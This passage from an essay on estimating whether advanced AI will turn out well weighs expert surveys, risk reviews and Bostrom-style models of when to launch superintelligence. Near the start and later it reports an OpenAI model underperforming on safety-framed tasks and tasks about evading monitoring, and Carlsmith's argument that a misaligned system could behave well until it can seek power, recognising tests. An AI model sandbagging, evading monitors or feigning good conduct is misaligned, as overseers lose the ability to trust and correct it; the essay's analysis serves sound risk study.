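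The drop also has a more reassuring interpretation. It was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought the model could arguably have refused many of the tasks openly, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found the problem and published it, as a competent developer should. A forecaster might reasonably judge the whole episode 1.5 times as likely in bad worlds as in good ones, which alone would lower a 60% estimate to 50%. If the medical results and DeepMind's finding are each about 1.1 times as likely in good worlds as in bad ones, the three together give about 55%.

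### Why safe behaviour by weak systems proves little

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong aims to be low. Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the current risk, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

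For that reason, the finding is reassuring about the present but is almost no evidence about how the Singularity will go. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one whatever its aims, so the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that its aims are good. If 99% of good worlds and 95% of bad ones would get through this stage of AI development without a catastrophe, getting through it raises the chance of a good outcome only from 60% to 61%.

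The reason is also temporary, because models lose some of the protection that weakness provides as they become more capable. In November METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's report, on the dangers of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

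Carlsmith warns that a system with harmful long-term aims might behave well long after its release, because seeking power openly would risk detection and correction. It would change its behaviour only when it had a better chance of gaining power. If so, even a long record of good conduct would be poor evidence of how the system would behave once it was powerful.

Experience with weak systems is still useful. Many failures are clumsy, such as misunderstanding instructions or exploiting a fault in the scoring, and are easy to see in weak systems. If developers fix these failures and the fixes keep working in each more capable model, the forecaster has some reason for optimism. Anthropic relies partly on this kind of experience when it argues that its newer models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. But it acknowledges a limitation of this argument, which is that a model's abilities and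 tendencies might change suddenly as developers make it larger.

A test is more informative if it gives a capable system a real opportunity to misbehave and good reason to believe nobody is watching. A system with harmful aims would then be much more likely to misbehave than a safe one, so good behaviour would be stronger evidence of safety. Such tests are becoming hard to design, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise them more often than it believes. If a safe model and a dangerous one both know they are being tested, both will behave well, and the forecaster will learn almost nothing.

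## Weighing surveys and expert forecasts

A forecaster who has estimated the odds can compare that estimate with other people's. Thousands of researchers, forecasters and members of the public have answered questions about how advanced AI will turn out. But surveys rarely ask whether the transition will be better than a stated baseline, and small changes in a question can double the answer.

### The surveys of 2026

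The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, runs a large forecasting panel called LEAP, described in its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month, LEAP surveys the public and experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. It also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

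*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public on its panel expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every expert thought a positive impact was 51% likely, all of them might choose "positive", and the share would be 100%.

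The next survey, in May and June, asked about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' answers without either assumption, and September forecasts by four leading AI models:

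| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

If the transition happens, the relevant estimate is the 10% for rapid progress, not the 5%. That is 8 percentage points higher than the estimate for slow progress. The question covers only deaths, not tyranny. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

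In June and July the panel turned to benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Yet most groups expected the world's average life satisfaction, 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. By that measure the transition would bring almost no benefit, but the measure doesn't count added years of life. A person who lives ten more years at 5.5 gains those years without raising the average.

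### What AI researchers said in 2016 and 2023

The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. Respondents, who have published at leading AI conferences, answer questions about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assign probabilities, totalling 100%, to five kinds of long-run impact it could have on humanity.

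*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that 352 researchers answered, 21% of those contacted. The respondents' median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one.

The 2023 survey was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received responses from 2,778 researchers, and 2,704 of them answered the question about impact. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives both the medians and the means:

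| Long-run impact on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example if human flourishing grows rapidly | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |
| **Total** | **75%** | **100%** |

Among respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48.4% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance, and 58.6% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. So most respondents didn't expect only one kind of future.

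### Why medians mislead

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. In the table the medians add up to only 75%, although each respondent's own answers had to add up to 100%. The missing 25% is not a catch-all for unknown outcomes. It appears because a different person may give the middle answer in each row. Suppose three people divide their probability among good, neutral and bad outcomes:

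| | Good | Neutral | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Second person | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Third person | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Mean** | **33%** | **33%** | **33%** |

For estimating the probability of a good outcome, the means in the 2023 survey are a better starting point than the medians. The means are 52% for good outcomes, 27% for bad and 21% for neutral. Means always add up to 100% if each person's answers do. The medians add up to 15%, which suggests that respondents thought every outcome unlikely.

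A median can also hide disagreement. If 51 people think extinction has a 1% chance and 50 think it has a 30% chance, the median is 1%. If one person in the first group switches to 30%, the median becomes 30%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in early 2024 presented the 2023 median as researchers' belief that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. But about 38% of the researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave them at least 25%.

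### How wording changes the answer

Grace and her colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They divided respondents at random among three versions of the question, each naming a different cause or period:

| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
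| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the last row should not be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. The difference between the two means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

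The format of a question also affects the answers. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9% when respondents had to divide 100% among five options, but the mean for extinction or disempowerment was about 16% when they considered it alone. Quoting only one of these figures can make the same researchers look calm or alarmed. Wording changes the expected date too. In the combined forecast, machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but don't reach a 50% chance of being able to take over all occupations until 2116.

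Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events. People with no feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million may use "1%" to mean "very unlikely". The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who handle numbers more often.

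LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid. titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread this long question. The LEAP team corrected the report's wording but said the error did not affect the main findings. LEAP had chosen this form so that it could score the answers later, but the questions that are easiest to score are often not the ones people most want answered.

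Differences in wording can also create a false trend. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the 2023 question was about the speed of all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an answer. Neither result is a forecast of how the transition will go, because someone who thinks it has an 80% chance of going well may still want to slow down to raise that chance to 90%.

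### Experts against trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, but the two groups remained far apart. The specialists put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. AI specialists put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%.

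A smaller project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

No single figure represents both groups. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which is close to the concerned group's view. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 1.7%, which is much closer to the sceptics'. A forecaster who reports only "the average expert view" has therefore favoured one side through the choice of formula.

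The answers to the tournament's short-run questions about AI are now known, which helps somewhat. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, on average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, while specialists had given them 24.6%. Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. But progress on one test tends to go with progress on others, so these results amount to fewer independent observations than there were questions.

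Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

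These errors concern the speed of AI progress, not its danger, so they don't show that the concerned group is right about extinction. But they matter to anyone whose low estimate of the danger depends on expecting slow progress. Suppose a forecaster accepts the LEAP experts' catastrophe figures for 2100, which are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and treats those as the only two possibilities. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% then doubles the chance of catastrophe, from 4% to 8%. Faster progress would also bring the medical benefits sooner.

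Superforecasters sometimes expect more harm than experts do. In 2026 they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%. The biggest disagreement is about whether harm on that scale could grow to kill hundreds of millions.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters match or beat the best people at traditional questions, but says researchers don't yet know how well they do on other kinds, such as what would follow if a certain event happened. The danger of the transition is a question of this kind. Four AI models gave a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, with individual estimates from 1.5% to 7.5%, while the experts gave 2%. The models' estimate is not an independent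 check on the experts' because the models learned from human writing, including many of the arguments that shaped the experts' views.

### Events that nobody can practise on

Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, so after a few hundred forecasts anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it has never happened before and there would be no survivors to score a correct forecast.

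Waiting for evidence does little to show which forecaster is better. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe by 2050 a 2% chance and another gives it 20%. If 2050 arrives without one, the first person had given that result a 98% chance and the second 80%. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, so a quarter of a century without a catastrophe would be only slight evidence that the first person was the better forecaster.

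A good record on short-run questions is useful only if the same skill applies to long-run ones. It may apply to the speed of technical progress, where past trends help, but publishing machine learning papers does little to prepare someone to judge whether governments would control a superhuman system. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly.

### Who answers, and why

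Only 15% of the researchers that AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. It offered them $50 and described the subject vaguely so that people would not join because of their opinions. Women, industry researchers and highly cited researchers were less likely to reply. Grace and her colleagues found no sign of a strong bias, but they could compare only public facts such as career and region, not opinions. Of those who answered, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If those who didn't answer were half as likely to do so, the share among everyone contacted would be 22%.

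In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who expect a disaster are more likely to make preventing it their career, so this figure partly reflects who enters the field. The opposite selection may affect AI researchers, since someone who thinks the field will end in catastrophe has a reason to leave it. Trained forecasters also disagree with one another. One group, 13 members of the forecasting organization Samotsvety, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe.

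A large sample does not remove errors that its members share. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average answer is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With 2,778 researchers and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about ten. Researchers read the same papers and hear the same famous people, so a correlation of 0.1 is not high. Some methods deliberately let opinions influence one another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of AI risks in late 2025 in which experts rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and revised their answers over three rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, and the discussion can correct mistakes, but experts who agree at the end of it are no longer independent witnesses.

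Estimates by single well-known people need even more caution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he had answered the 2023 question about AI advances, his 25% would have raised the mean by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. He may have seen useful evidence in unreleased systems, but others can't learn what it is from his number alone. His position also gives him conflicting motives, because a frightening estimate could make his company's products seem powerful but could also bring stricter laws. Like Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10%, his figure is most useful as evidence of how much informed people disagree.

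### How far to move

Forecasters should convert a survey's results into an answer to their own question before comparing them with their own estimate. The 2023 researchers gave good outcomes a 52% chance and neutral ones 21%, without naming a baseline. The chance of a net benefit is 52% if none of the neutral outcomes would be better than the forecaster's baseline, and 73% if all of them would be.

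The forecaster can then move part of the way towards that figure. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the best fraction of the distance to move is

*s*<sup>2</sup> / (*s*<sup>2</sup> + *t*<sup>2</sup>),

where *s* is the typical error in the forecaster's own estimate and *t* is the typical error in the survey's, including any error in the translation. Someone who thinks their own number could easily be wrong by 20 points, and the survey's by 35, should move 400/1,625, or about a quarter of the way. If they have read much of what the respondents have read, they should move less. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors, the fraction falls to about 16%.

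After the findings of 2026, the forecaster put the chance of a good outcome at about 55%. Moving a quarter of the way towards 52% lowers this to 54%, and moving a quarter of the way towards 73% raises it to about 60%, so the survey changes the estimate little. Someone who had started at 5% should move much further, to between 17% and 22%, or find a good reason to think that thousands of researchers are wrong.

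The forecaster should adjust their estimate once for all the surveys, not once for each, because the respondents are similar people who share many sources. A larger adjustment would make sense if a group had a good record on nearly the same question, but nobody has such a record on whether the Singularity will be net beneficial.

The reasons people give can justify a larger change to an estimate than their numbers do. In LEAP's survey on catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed 10% of humanity. A forecaster can study how governments responded to earlier accidents and revise the estimate accordingly.

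## Asking what odds would justify going ahead

Someone who puts the chance of a good outcome at 55% or 60% still has to decide whether those odds justify going ahead. Accepting a 20% risk of killing everyone would be absurd if the gain were only a slightly richer world, but it might be reasonable if humanity were about to die out anyway. The highest acceptable risk therefore depends on what people would gain, what would happen to them otherwise, and whether waiting would make the transition safer.

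### Roulette and surgery

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) asks whether readers would play one round for a million dollars, with one bullet in six chambers. Most people with comfortable lives would refuse. But someone who was broke and had a disease they couldn't afford to treat might accept, because they would have less to lose and the money might save them.

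A civilisation faces what Baum calls a "great downside dilemma" when a technology would greatly improve life if it worked and could destroy civilisation if it failed. One such dilemma arose in 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, when some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, though their report called for more work on the question, and the test went ahead. Baum expects AGI to pose the same dilemma with a much higher probability of catastrophe.

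In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom puts everyone alive in the position of the sick player, so he prefers the comparison with heart surgery. Untreated heart disease carries a small risk of death that accumulates daily, while the operation carries a larger risk all at once. Whether and when to operate depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk and partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

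The comparison with surgery is misleading about who bears the risk. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, but a failed superintelligence would also kill the patient's children and everyone who had refused to take the risk.

### The limit when the choice is now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

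(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* is below 97%. To allow for the quality of life as well, let *m* be the yearly death rate and *q* the quality of each year, with 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after it. The limit is then

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

| Years of life left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
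|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives because ageing turns out to be hard to stop. Even then, the rule allows a one-in-three risk of killing everyone.

Baum had made the same calculation with population instead of lifespan. If AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population at the same quality of life, the expected population is the same with or without it. If success would multiply the population by ten, the break-even chance of extinction is 90%, and for a thousand it is 99.9%. Baum left open whether anyone should accept such gambles. Many people will take these numbers as a reason to distrust expected values when one possible outcome is human extinction.

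The 97% limit also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only 1% of people got it and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the limit would fall to 25%. The rule also leaves out fates worse than death. A commenter under the forum version of the paper noted that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude.

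When another commenter described 97% as the acceptable risk under Bostrom's rule, Bostrom replied that calling it "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The rule shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. It leaves out much that matters, so he goes on to more complicated models.

### When waiting makes a launch safer

In practice people could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting a little longer then has a cost, because some people die before they can benefit, and a gain, because everyone still alive has a better chance of surviving the launch. Expected life is longest if people launch when these balance, which happens when the risk has fallen to

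(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*).

Here *k* is the rate of safety progress, expressed like a continuously compounded interest rate. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105. The table gives the launch threshold and the best wait for three starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
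| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only in the middle. If safety improves very fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, there is little to wait for. The longest waits come from a very high starting risk combined with slow progress. From 95%, with the risk falling by 1% a year, the best wait is 31 years. (Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years for this case, a slip that a commenter found by rerunning the model.)

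These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. People often care less about distant benefits, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3% a year. In the choice between now and never, 40 expected years are then worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. An ordinary amount of impatience is therefore enough to reject the 97% figure, even without special caution.

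Better lives after the launch pull the other way, and risk aversion pushes back again. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the effects are:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count 3% less each year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
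| People are averse to risking the years they have | 8.4 years | 21% |

Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait in this example would still be about three and a half years, because dying in a failed launch would mean missing all of it. The advice to wait several years is therefore fairly stable here, and so is the advice to launch at a risk of 15% to 25%, which is far above what any regulator would accept for an aircraft or a drug.

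### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Researchers can study only weaker systems before AGI exists, so they have to guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers finish the easier problems.

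In one of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 3.6 months would remove 30% of the risk, while five years of work at 5% a year before AGI existed would remove only 23%. A starting risk of 20% would fall to 14% after the first 3.6 months and to about 10% after another year. If he discounts later years and assumes a better life afterwards and some risk aversion, the best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80%.

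If time is much more useful after AGI arrives, reaching AGI early can be worthwhile. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety would improve by 5% a year until then, and the present risk is 20%. The best plan in the model is to reach AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate before the launch. If weaker AI made the world dangerous enough to double the death rate, the best pause with a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine instead lowered the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause with a starting risk of 50% would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

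The plan depends heavily on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra worked less well when a task was framed as safety research, which is a reason to doubt that AI will help willingly at the critical moment. The plan also requires someone to be able to pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the leader is ahead by only "a small number of months", so a pause of 1.3 years would outlast the lead and need an agreement between rivals. Hurrying to the point where the pause begins could make that agreement harder to reach.

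### A policy instead of a date

All these waiting times were calculated on the assumption that people know the risk. In Bostrom's last model, they don't. When AGI arrives, the risk may be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely. Developers run a test every time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and they update their estimate by Bayes' rule after each result. At every moment they either launch or keep working.

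The best plan then depends on the test results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, which they couldn't do if they fixed the date in advance. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, which is still an improvement because fewer people die while waiting. Testing improved the expected result in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4%, partly because Bostrom assumed that the tests were infrequent and not very sensitive.

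Such a policy is worth having only if the tests are informative and the people in charge act on the results. Informative tests are hard to ensure when systems can recognise them, and a company that has already promised investors a launch may find reasons to discount a failure. Bostrom acknowledges that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results.

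### The same odds on an impersonal view

The discussion so far has counted only people alive today. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, a delay does very little harm compared with extinction. Bostrom made this comparison in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, and later summarized the paper as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion years after a successful transition, and that a delay would cut the risk of failure from 20% to 19%. Expected flourishing is 0.80 × 1 billion years without the delay and 0.81 × (1 billion − *d*) years with a delay of *d* years. The second figure is larger for any delay shorter than about 12 million years.

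Nobody could wait that long in safety, because something else would destroy humanity first. The real cost of delay on this view is the danger from everything other than AI, the state risk of the rocket comparison. Binder proposed a rule for this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom also summarises. People should launch when the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportion to its size, only as fast as the background danger is eating it away. If *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, this happens when the risk of launching has fallen to

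*δ*/(*δ* + *k*).

This is almost Bostrom's own formula, with the chance that humanity dies this year in place of the chance that a person does. The second chance is far larger, and that explains most of the disagreement between the two views. Take a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and a background risk of 0.1% a year. Binder's rule says to wait until the launch risk is just under 1%, which takes 29 years. Bostrom's model says to wait eight months. Here is how launching immediately compares with waiting 29 years on each view:

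| | Launch now | Wait 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 20% | 0.9% |
| Expected years of life left for people alive now | 1,120 | 692 |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 80% | 96% |

The same odds support opposite verdicts, because launching now gives people alive today an average of over 400 more years each, while waiting gives humanity a much better chance of having a future. But in Bostrom's model, about half the people alive today would die during the wait.

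The two views move closer together when humanity faces more danger from other causes. If the risk of extinction from those causes were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, Binder's threshold would rise to about 9%. Baum considers a case where AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it. Launching would then raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%, so even someone who cared only about humanity's survival might go ahead. Baum concludes that making the world less desperate makes a dangerous launch less tempting, so preventing nuclear war and reducing poverty would also help with the risks of AI.

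### Wealth, longer life and spending on safety

Bostrom's results depend on superintelligence extending life. If it only made people richer, the acceptable risk could be much lower. The economist Charles Jones studies this choice between growth and survival in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He finds that the acceptable risk depends on *γ*, the measure introduced earlier of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

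In lecture slides, Jones (2025) considers a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If *γ* is 2 or 3, the limit drops to 2% or less because wellbeing has a ceiling. When *γ* is 2, doubling someone's income closes half the gap to that ceiling, and doubling it again closes only a quarter of the original gap.

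Longer life changes this, because it is the same kind of good that the gamble puts at risk. If AI cured enough disease to halve the death rate, even people with a *γ* of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%, because only their total risk of death matters to them, whether the cause is cancer or AI. Bostrom's simplest rule would allow 50% for the same improvement, since halving the death rate raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80.

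The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends more on medical progress than on economic growth. The LEAP experts' 10% estimate for a catastrophe under rapid progress includes disasters that most people would survive. A 10% risk of killing everyone would be five times what greater wealth alone would justify at these values of *γ*, but it would be acceptable in exchange for halving mortality.

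Jones also considers paying to reduce the risk, as well as launching or waiting. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people already pay to avoid other dangers, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If people faced that risk within the next 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending was. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if only people alive today count. On the estimate cited earlier, that is about 10,000 times the share of world output spent specifically on existential risk in 2020.

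Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing to work on safety. In August 2025 he announced that his code for calculating the best pauses had contained an error, and that under the corrected code, pausing was worthwhile in some cases where it had not been under the original.

### The restriction to existing people

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only existing people, and that this choice settles the answer before any calculation. One commenter, Habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. This is partly right. With 40 years of life to lose and 1,400 to gain, Bostrom's first rule justifies a gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3%, which rules out alchemists and most faith healers. But it would have justified gambling on a 5% chance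 in the year 1000, and then everyone born since would probably never have existed.

Bostrom replied that the paper's title states the restriction. He added that governments also spend far more on present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future, and that his earlier papers had concentrated just as heavily on the impersonal view. Philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it. Habryka answered that the paper doesn't keep its claims conditional. Its claim about surgery and roulette, for example, appears without any reminder that it holds only on one view. Häggström suspects that the restriction will give Bostrom an excuse to disown the reckless conclusions that readers draw from the paper. Bostrom conceded in the discussion that people may well quote it loosely to support acceleration.

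Existing people also want things other than long and pleasant lives. Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed. He had considered concern for relatives and thought it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would favor waiting for their grandchildren's sake, while those grandchildren would favor hurrying for their grandparents' sake. He replied that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it. But he said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had "(lamely) set aside for possible future work". In his introduction to the forum version, he also warns that choosing a timeline all things considered would require weighing other important factors.

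It is unclear how strong that wish is. A commenter who supported Bostrom noted that birth rates are falling and that politicians mostly argue about people alive today. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way. This is evidence against assuming that most people hold an impersonal view. But it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction, and a fairly weak concern is enough to change Bostrom's results.

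Another commenter showed this by rerunning the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 6%, and most people never expected to have the roughly 110 years they would give up.

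### Consent

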